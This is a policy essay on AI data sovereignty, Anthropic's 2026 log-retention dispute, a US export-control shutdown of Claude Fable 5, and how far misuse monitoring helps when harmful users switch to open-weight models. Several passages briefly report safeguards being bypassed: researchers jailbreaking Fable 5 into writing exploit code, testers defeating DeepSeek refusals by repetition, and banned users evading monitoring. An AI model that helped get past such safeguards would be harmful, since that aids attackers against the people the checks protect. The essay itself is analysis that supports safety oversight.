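Level 1 is essentially data localization. A provider assesses its own compliance, submits the evidence to a national authority, and doesn't have to prove that it could resist an American order. At level 2, an American-owned company must show that it has prevented access by foreign governments. A strict auditor might conclude that no company subject to the CLOUD Act can do this, while a lenient one might accept encryption and a promise to fight orders in court. The provider would choose and pay the auditor, subject to rules on independence.

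The Commission could approve the United States for level 3 only if it found, among other things, that the country had an adequacy decision and no power to force providers to disrupt their services. If the Court of Justice annulled the Data Privacy Framework, American providers would therefore also lose their chance at level 3. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the CLOUD Act already made level 3 difficult for American companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. She also said that most public services would need only levels 1 and 2.

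The proposal affects AI services in two main ways. First, public buyers of AI systems would have to give some credit for "Union added value", such as using European technology. The Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120, so a clearly better American model could still win. Second, at levels 2 and 3, a provider could not let anyone use data generated by the service to train an AI system operated from outside the EU. It is less clear when a chatbot rented over the internet would count as a cloud service. Virkkunen described the four levels as a way for both cloud and AI providers to demonstrate their sovereignty.

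If the levels do apply to chatbots, they could change how misuse monitoring works. Suppose a French hospital needed level 2 and rented an American model. The provider would have to keep the hospital's prompts, metadata and usage records in the EU, and its staff in California probably could not open a flagged conversation. It would need reviewers in Europe and a way to keep the parent company from seeing what those reviewers saw. Investigators would find it harder to link an attacker's activity at the hospital to accounts elsewhere. Read literally, the training ban would also stop an American provider from using the hospital's chats to improve its misuse classifiers, which are AI systems themselves.

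None of this is law yet. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption, after negotiations between the European Parliament and national governments. Eurosmart (2026), a European industry group, wants to remove exceptions that would let data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, calls the proposal discriminatory in a statement by Peters (2026), *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. By contrast, Irion (2026) argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it would probably preserve the status quo. If most public services end up at level 1, as Virkkunen's remarks suggest they might, American providers could keep much of their public-sector business by using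 European data centres.

### Lost trust or a pretext?

Castro and McQuinn accept that American surveillance angered people abroad, but argue that governments used the anger as "cover" for protectionism. A government can distrust the NSA and still want to help local companies or read its own citizens' messages. The details of a law are better evidence of its purpose than the speeches supporting it. A government mainly worried about American spying would keep data out of American companies' control and welcome strong encryption, while one that wanted more control at home would demand a local copy of the data and the encryption keys.

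By this test, Russia's law looks mostly like a pretext, because it allows copies of the data to remain where American agencies can demand them, and a later law targeted encryption directly. China's law also seems better explained by domestic control than by a loss of trust, since the companies that must store data locally must also help the authorities.

British Columbia, by contrast, had no large cloud industry to protect when it required public bodies to keep personal information in Canada in 2004, before the Snowden disclosures. The province acted after a plan to hire an American-owned company to run part of its health insurance system raised fears of American access to data under the USA PATRIOT Act. It relaxed the rule in 2021, when public bodies wanted to use more online services. Fear of American access can therefore lead to a localization law without much protectionism, though that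 fear may fade once the law becomes inconvenient.

The EU court rulings are the hardest to explain as protectionism. The Commission had negotiated both annulled agreements and defended them in court, and European businesses relied on them. The Court of Justice had also struck down the EU's own law on storing telephone and internet records in April 2014. Critics reply that Europe holds the United States to a standard that European intelligence agencies may not meet, because the EU treaties leave national security largely to member states. This complaint about unequal scrutiny is reasonable, but it does not show that the judges wanted to help European companies.

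The Commission is fairly open about having several motives for the 2026 proposal. It cites foreign laws that require access to data, but it also wants to make European industry more competitive. The extra points for European-made hardware do not help keep conversations secret. Global Trade Alert (2026), which monitors trade policy, rates four measures in the proposal as likely to harm foreign businesses. When Commission president Ursula von der Leyen presented the package, she spoke mainly about dependence, saying Europe could not rely on others for technology that keeps "our hospitals running, our energy grids stable", according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

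Level 3 would exclude an American-owned provider even if only its customers held the encryption keys, so that it could read none of their data. This makes little sense as a defence against surveillance, but fear of losing access to a service can justify it. Encryption would not help a hospital if Washington ordered its provider to cut off service.

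## What happened when Anthropic required 30 days of logs in 2026?

Business customers can't write their demands about data into law as governments can, so they have to bargain with the provider. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of log retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Several large companies kept the models away from sensitive work. On 1 September, 84 days after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced a replacement that lets customers hold the logs themselves.

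### The rule of 9 June

The rule took effect on 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. It covered Fable 5, its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, and any later model that Anthropic judged similarly capable. Anthropic applied it on every platform that offered these models, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to change anything, because Anthropic already kept the chats of consumers and other businesses. A ZDR customer that bought directly from Anthropic could turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest. Customers who used the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud also had to turn on retention, but their logs stayed in their own Amazon or Google environment.

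Anthropic required the logs mainly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It also expected the logs to help it "identify and reduce false positives", according to the June announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Staff could open conversations only in limited cases, such as after a flag for serious harm. Anthropic promised to delete the logs automatically after 30 days, unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and see a record of who had looked at their data.

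Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the logging requirement would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. The company saw "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but considered the logs essential for catching sophisticated attacks.

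### The first objections

Microsoft reacted within a day. On 10 June news broke that it was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. Reuters reported that the concerns were about customer data and confidential information.

Two days later Anthropic withdrew both models under a US government order unrelated to the logs, and they returned on 1 July. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the withdrawal, which gave large companies' lawyers little time to review the terms.

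The best-known public warnings came in July. Semafor reported that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, said on CNBC that business customers were "livid" at paying AI companies that would end up with their intellectual property. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that companies "pay for intelligence twice", first with money and then with the knowledge they must reveal to get useful answers. Both were complaining about AI companies learning their customers' trade secrets, which is a broader concern than how long logs are kept. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) nevertheless presents both warnings as following from the controversy over the retention rule.

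Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train models on business customers' data by default, and the June rule did not change that. But customers cannot easily verify this, and a provider cannot misuse text it has already deleted. Anthropic is also a potential competitor to many of its customers. When someone at a venture-capital event asked why companies should trust Anthropic not to steal their business, Syed Mohiuddin, its head of healthcare, called that "a fair question", because Anthropic sells applications as well as models.

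Regulated firms had more practical objections, which Anthropic described in September. A bank that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal documents, drug safety reports or information that could move a share price. The firms wanted any reviewer to be one of their own trained employees, so tighter controls on Anthropic's reviewers would not have solved this problem.

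An adviser to companies adopting AI told Forlini that many had an "almost allergic reaction" and that the industry "totally rejected" the rule. The adviser spoke anonymously because their firm works closely with Anthropic, which gave them a reason to be polite and gives the criticism some weight. But "totally" is an exaggeration, since some companies kept using Fable 5 for less sensitive work.

### OpenAI's promise and Anthropic's change of course

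OpenAI saw an opportunity and on 19 August published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), promising that eligible API customers could keep zero data retention on its most advanced models. The post criticised "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, though it did not name Anthropic. OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system for finding patterns across requests without showing the text to its staff.

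OpenAI's promise was less firm than it sounded. In its developer guide, OpenAI had already reserved the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models, and it did not give up that right in the August post.

The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to change its rule. A source told Sophia, writing for Reuters, that business customers would still have to keep 30 days of logs but could store them in their own cloud accounts. The source said Anthropic had been working on the plan for months with more than 100 customers. If so, OpenAI's announcement did not cause the change, though it may have affected when Anthropic made the plan public.

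Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Under EFS, the customer stores the logs, and Anthropic's software scans them and sends any alerts to the customer's security team. Anthropic said it had consulted a quarter of the hundred largest American companies and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention.

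Anthropic gave up its logs only temporarily and only for eligible customers, although headlines such as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggested no such limits. As The Stack pointed out, companies using EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. They gained control over where the logs are kept and which people can read them.

EFS entered public beta in November, Kovacs (2026) reported on the 24th in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google. Customers who use Claude through Microsoft's cloud did not yet have access.

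### Limits that continued after September

Some companies were not satisfied with the new plan. On 14 September, two weeks after Anthropic announced it, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that large firms were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use. Li's (2026) detailed Chinese summary of that report, *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, lists what several of them had done. The table adds Microsoft's limits from June and each company's commercial interests.

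| Company | Reported limit | Relevant interests |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Limited employees' use of Fable 5 during a legal review | Sells competing AI tools, but also resells Claude and has invested in Anthropic |
| Palantir | Stopped offering Fable to customers through its platform | Sells systems that run AI models under the customer's control |
| Nvidia | Uses Fable only for less sensitive tasks, such as work on open-source software | Makes its own Nemotron models, but has invested in Anthropic |
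| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm | Bars Fable from work on its proprietary security software | None reported |
| A large US utility | Abandoned a test of Fable on core power systems, but uses Anthropic's products in finance and human resources | None reported |
| Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company | Allows Claude for public and general material, but not proprietary data | None reported |

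Palantir and the utility both wanted a ZDR guarantee that Anthropic could not withdraw. EFS, the self-storage option, did not give them one. Li reports that companies had to apply for it and that Anthropic kept the right to cancel it. Anthropic's change of terms in June may have made it harder to convince customers that new terms would last. Palantir accepted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with zero retention, so the dispute sent at least some business to a competitor.

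Most of these companies restricted particular tasks but did not leave Anthropic altogether. Some foreign cloud customers did something similar after 2013, moving a sensitive database and leaving everything else with an American provider. Novo Nordisk's limit may not be a response to the June rule, since it covers Claude in general and resembles a standard policy on trade secrets.

The loudest critics were also selling alternatives. Nadella warned about AI companies while Microsoft, according to Li, was courting OpenAI's business customers with a system for private servers. Microsoft had also begun cancelling its developers' Claude Code licences in favour of its own GitHub Copilot, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, so it had more than one reason to limit Claude. In June, Nvidia and Palantir had announced a joint product for American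 government agencies, which NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* advertises as keeping data and models "under customer control".

These interests don't make the objections false. Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic, which had agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, so they also had a reason to want it to succeed. The utility and Booz Allen had no obvious product to promote. Anthropic, for its part, chose the customers whose praise appeared in its September announcement, and many of those customers had helped design EFS.

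### Was this about government access?

The dispute is good evidence that customers care who holds their conversations. Anthropic had predicted the resistance and called the logs essential, yet it gave up holding them itself within three months. Few companies would spend that long redesigning a product with more than 100 customers over a complaint they considered trivial.

The episode is much weaker evidence that users fear intelligence agencies. The published objections are mainly about financial and medical regulation, client confidentiality and competitors learning trade secrets. Nearly all the companies named are American, and section 702 does not allow agencies to target Americans. Palantir and Booz Allen even sell to American intelligence agencies. A French law firm or a Brazilian oil company might have had different objections, but the reports hardly cover such firms.

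Some customers may also have feared government access without mentioning it. A company that depends on government contracts has little reason to complain publicly about surveillance, and "confidentiality" can include keeping documents from the authorities. Different fears can lead to the same demand for zero retention, so an interviewer could ask customers to rank specific risks, such as a court order, a leak by an employee and a competitor's use of their data.

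Companies might still worry about revealing their know-how even if providers completely deleted every prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI both collect some metadata about how businesses use their models. Li reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company used some of it to improve its models. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its metadata and does not train on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. A company worried about revealing how its employees work would therefore need to ask about metadata as well as logs.

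The outcome also depended on who complained. The customers who won the change included the largest banks in the United States, whose lawyers and security teams could negotiate the details. The woman in Lyon had no such influence, and neither the rule nor its replacement affected consumer accounts like hers.

### What did the interim exception mean for safety?

Anthropic called the 30-day logs essential in its risk report. About three weeks later, it let eligible customers use the same class of model without those logs until EFS was ready.

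This may have been a reasonable risk. Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible, and a bank it has vetted is less likely to be planning a cyberattack than an anonymous buyer. But vetting does little against someone who steals the bank's API key, a risk that Anthropic had cited to defend the logs.

The exception suggests that Anthropic thought it could tolerate a few months without these logs for trusted customers, or that it could not keep refusing those customers. Anthropic could help outsiders judge the requirement by publishing how many serious cases it found through the logs between June and September that its checks on single exchanges had missed. If there were none, the case for requiring logs from vetted customers would be weaker, although three months may be too short to catch a rare attack.

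### How much business did the rule cost?

The best public figures on Fable's sales come from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. It tracks AI spending by more than 70,000 American businesses, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, lists Fable 5 at 8.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models in July. Zhao (2026), in *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, which summarises a *Financial Times* article of 23 August, puts the share at about 11%. The shares of the ten models in Willison's list add up to only 63%, so the two figures may differ in what they count as well as in the period they cover.

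Analysts and investors mainly blamed Fable's high price and the fact that older models were good enough for most work. Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, soon overtook it. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also named data retention as an obstacle. (Zhao's article attributes the retention rule to the Trump administration, but Anthropic's own documents present it as the company's decision.)

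The rule can explain only part of Fable's low share because it changed nothing for businesses without ZDR. Suppose ZDR customers accounted for a fifth of the spending Ramp tracks and the rule stopped all of them from buying Fable. Other customers would then have spent about 13.75% of their Anthropic budgets on it (11% divided by 0.8). If ZDR customers had bought it at the same rate, Fable's overall share would have been less than three percentage points higher. Anthropic's lost revenue would probably have been smaller still, because these customers could buy its other models with zero retention.

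This calculation may not apply to Anthropic's whole business. The largest banks probably don't buy most of their AI with Ramp cards, and they are among the customers most likely to insist on ZDR. A few of them could matter a lot to Anthropic, which told investors it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year.

Total revenue is even less informative. Willison reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, and the rule was introduced during that period. Sales might have grown faster without the rule, but the government's withdrawal of Fable 5 also slowed growth in June. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August. Its ZDR promise can't explain much of that growth, because it came only days before the figure appeared. The *Financial Times* attributed the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

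Anthropic could estimate the rule's effect by comparing customers who had ZDR before June with similar businesses that did not. Both groups faced the same prices and withdrawal, but only the first had to accept new logs. If the ZDR group spent a smaller share on Fable in July and August and then caught up after zero retention returned in September, the rule would be the likely cause. The comparison group is especially important for the later months because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and responded to complaints about price on the same day it changed the retention policy. Neither Anthropic nor Ramp has published separate spending figures for the two groups.

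## Where can users go, and what does safety lose when they leave?

Palantir responded to Anthropic's log rule by turning to OpenAI, another American company under the same laws. Users who want to avoid American providers can choose a European or Chinese service. They can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on rented servers or their own computer. Each choice exposes their conversations to different people, and some let harmful users escape misuse monitoring.

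### Who could read the chats, and who could cut off the model?

| Where the model runs | Who could obtain the chats | Who could cut off access | Misuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American provider | The provider and US authorities | The provider or the US government | Yes |
| A European provider | The provider and its national authorities, sometimes US authorities | The provider or its government | Depends on the provider |
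| A Chinese hosted service | The provider and Chinese authorities | The provider, the Chinese government or the user's own government | Chinese law requires it |
| An open-weight model on rented servers | The hosting company and any government with power over it | The host, but the user can take the model elsewhere | None by the developer |
| An open-weight model on the user's own machine | Anyone who gets into the machine | Nobody | None |

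Moving to another American provider can change the retention terms and the price, but the CLOUD Act and section 702 still apply. Switching also gives users little protection against losing access. In June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the US government's request and told the government who they were, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*.

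Europe's best-known provider is Mistral, a French company that also publishes open-weight models. US authorities can't simply order a French company to hand over data unless it does enough business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction or keeps the data with an American cloud company. But a 2015 law lets French agencies intercept communications with the prime minister's authorisation and without a judge's warrant. The French state can also tax or arrest the woman in Lyon, so moving to Mistral might expose her chats to the government that can do her the most harm.

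China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services, which do not need a court's approval first. DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company stores its chatbot users' data in China. Since 2023, chatbot providers serving the Chinese public have had to act against users who break the law, keep records of what they did and report those users to the authorities. Chinese services therefore monitor for misuse too, under laws that forbid a good deal of political speech.

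Several governments have restricted DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority ordered it in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices soon afterwards, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app for about two months. The risk to an individual user depends on who they are. China cannot easily arrest a nurse in Lyon, but a Uyghur exile in the same city might endanger relatives in China by using DeepSeek.

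A company can run DeepSeek's downloadable model on its own or rented servers without sending any data to China. If it rents the servers from Amazon, US authorities could demand the data it stores there, so a company using a Chinese model can be exposed to American law but not Chinese law.

A model on the user's own machine removes the provider, but other people may still have access to the user's data. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, studied the published documentation for AI features in Apple, Android and Microsoft operating systems, and list other users of the computer, administrators, repair technicians and malware among those who might see the data. An assistant may also keep summaries and search indexes after finishing a task, or pass a difficult request to a remote server. Someone who runs a downloaded model in a simple offline program avoids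 the remote server, but police who seize the laptop may find the whole chat history on it.

### The order of 12 June

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could also take an American model away. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order covering Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from the models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

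The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the finding was minor. But if its tests were sound, the order denied ordinary customers a capability that attackers could easily get from another company.

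On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity, give the government earlier access to its new models, and show it threat reports before publishing them.

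The order could also lead companies to collect more data about their users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. A provider that asked for passports would hold another record that could be stolen or that governments could demand.

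### How did foreign governments and customers respond?

Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission also raised the matter with Washington. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

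Politicians who otherwise agree on little called for Europe to control its own AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French far-right politician Jordan Bardella and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter as saying that Europeans had always known of their dependence "but never really felt" it.

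Researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and operate its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts backed by data-centre investment and credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on companies to keep publishing open-weight models. Customers can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but they could be stuck with an ageing model if the company stopped releasing new ones.

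The law professor Théodore Christakis objected to the phrase "kill switch", which many Europeans used. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or an overreaction, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. The facts mostly support him, since Americans lost access too. But a hospital that depends on the model would have the same problem whatever Washington's motive.

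Customers' reactions are harder to measure. Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported that companies were reconsidering their reliance on closed models. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that many executives had been "very reluctant" to acknowledge the risk of an American cut-off. But few reports named a customer that had left, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

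### Surveillance is only one reason to leave

Almost all of the European reaction was about losing access rather than spying, and the two fears lead to different choices. Someone who fears American surveillance needs a provider outside American jurisdiction, or no provider at all, while someone worried about another cut-off could keep their data on an American cloud as long as they had a copy of the model to move elsewhere.

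Mistral sells protection against both. It offers models that customers run themselves and that no foreign government can switch off, which became "a procurement argument" after the shutdown, according to The Next Web. Its customers include the carmaker Stellantis and the shipping company CMA CGM. Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, with roughly 75% of its sales in Europe and 30% in France, according to French Tech Journal. Even if it reaches that target, its revenue will be less than 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue as of July. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year.

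Price helped keep businesses away from Fable 5, and some of the cheapest models are Chinese hosted services. A customer who moves to one of them to save money may expose more information to a government than before.

National policy can leave people with little choice of chatbot. Microsoft estimated that in 2025 DeepSeek had about 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in those countries, so these shares are weak evidence of what users there would prefer.

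Businesses have begun to use "sovereign AI", a term once applied mainly to governments, to mean running models on systems they control. Forlini connects this trend to fears about trade secrets and quotes the security executive Rob Gregory, who said companies were "trading control for responsibility". These companies must run and secure the system themselves, and may have to accept a weaker model.

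### How far behind are open-weight models?

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and also tracks hacking ability on its page *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

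| Test | Date | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Through most of 2025, UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability. Its newer estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

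Public benchmarks can make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, also had mixed results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and cost 40% less. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking. Someone who switches from Claude to Kimi K3 could therefore lose very little when drafting letters but much more when looking for software flaws.

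### What does it cost to run one?

Open-weight models are often cheaper to use. Running one of UK AISI's network simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, however, and customers who buy directly from DeepSeek send it their prompts. The savings are usually smaller than with DeepSeek. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, calculated that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2.

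Running the largest models privately takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls it by far the largest open-weight model. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill about ten high-end AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. To leave room for working memory, a company might rent 16 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $35,000 a month, however little anyone used the model. The monthly cost per employee would be $700 at a law firm with 50 staff and $35 at a company with 1,000, if the same chips could serve them all.

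A home user needs a much smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. The woman in Lyon could probably get useful advice about her employer from such a model if she had a suitable computer and knew how to set the model up.

### A formula for the harm avoided

Criminals can use the same alternatives. Suppose all harmful users start on one monitored model, and count the harm they would do there without monitoring as 100%. Let *s* be the share of harmful use that moves to an unmonitored model, and *p* the share of the remaining harm that monitoring prevents. Let *u* be the harm that a mover can still do, relative to what the same person could have done on the monitored model. The share of harm avoided is then

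(1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − *u*).

The first part is the harm that monitoring prevents among people who stay. The second is the harm that people who leave don't do because their new model is worse. With *s* = 0.4, *p* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.7, the first part is 18% and the second is 12%, for a total of 30%. If the unmonitored model is just as useful to criminals (*u* = 1), the second part disappears and the total falls to 18%.

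These values are invented, because nobody has measured *s*, *p* or *u*. The table shows how the total changes with other values, including ones that represent more effective monitoring.

| Share of harm monitoring prevents among those who stay | Nobody moves | 40% move, *u* = 0.4 | 40% move, *u* = 0.7 | 40% move, *u* = 0.9 | 40% move, *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 30% | 22% | 18% |
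| 60% | 60% | 60% | 48% | 40% | 36% |

Driving criminals away can reduce harm if their alternatives are poor enough. When monitoring prevents 30% of the harm (*p* = 0.3), displacement makes things worse only if *u* is above 0.7. Below that level, switching to a weaker model reduces the harm a criminal can do by more than monitoring would have. In general, displacement reduces safety only when *u* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the better the monitoring, the more safety can be lost when people leave.

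The second part counts as a benefit of monitoring only if monitoring made the criminals leave. If they left for a lower price, they would have used the weaker model anyway. Moving to another monitored provider also does less damage than the worst case in the table. If that provider's model is equally capable and its monitoring stops 30% of the harm, *u* is 0.7.

### Why the benefit shrinks as open models improve

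For many crimes, *u* is probably close to 1 already. A fraudster who needs a polite email in good Indonesian gains little from the world's best model. The capability gap matters more for difficult work, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, but open models are improving at that too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per release.

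Even if the gap stays at six months, it protects against any particular attack only temporarily. An attack that requires the best closed models in January may be possible with a downloadable model by July. UK AISI describes the interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best models can find and fix weaknesses. Monitoring is most valuable during those months, and if nobody uses them to fix weaknesses, it is much less valuable afterwards.

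*u* could even exceed 1. Closed models refuse many harmful requests, while anyone who has an open model's weights can often remove its refusals. UK AISI's testers could get past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals just by repeating a request a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks. If a criminal could do 20% more harm with an unrestricted open model, the total in the first example would fall to 10%.

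US policy may add to users' incentive to switch to open models. A White House framework provides for government review of some closed models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Do banned users move to other models?

In the best-documented case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The status reports described a larger effort that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that used AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the group's own systems. OpenAI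 banned the account and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics described, but the evidence about the operation comes largely from the user's own text.

Others use several models at once. GigaLaw's *Report Says Chinese, Russian Hackers Using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) summarises an earlier OpenAI report on users linked to China and Russia who combined ChatGPT with models such as DeepSeek for phishing and propaganda. Someone who already uses a second model can move the rest of their work to it within minutes of a ban.

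Chinese state-linked hackers appear to rely mainly on open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. OODA Loop reported that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving tasks to AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model used. It said DeepSeek was popular because it performed well and was easy to customise. These hackers may never have used Claude or ChatGPT, so their use of open-weight models does not show that monitoring drove them away.

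There is also evidence that some harmful users stayed. The criminals who stole API keys to use Claude evidently thought access was worth the trouble, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ban by opening another ChatGPT account. Providers could learn more by sharing technical details of the operations they shut down and checking their own systems for the same servers, malware or wording. They would still miss anyone who had switched to running a model on a private computer.

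### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not include lawful users. A bank that moves its work to another provider does not increase *s*, because it was not doing harm. The bank may get a worse model or pay more, and the provider it leaves loses revenue that helps pay for monitoring. Some lawful users are better off with an open model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

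The formula also leaves out people who give up because they expect a provider to catch them. If a quarter of the 40% who leave in the first example abandon their plans and the rest move to the weaker model, the harm avoided rises from 30% to 37%. Such deterrence probably works better on a teenager tempted by online fraud than on a salaried hacker in a state agency, who can ask for another tool.

Finally, a provider learns nothing from criminals who have left. OpenAI discovered the campaign against Japan's prime minister because someone involved in it still used ChatGPT to edit his paperwork. If he had used one of the group's own models for that as well, OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the fake accounts or the officials behind them.

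## Can misuse be detected without the provider reading the data?

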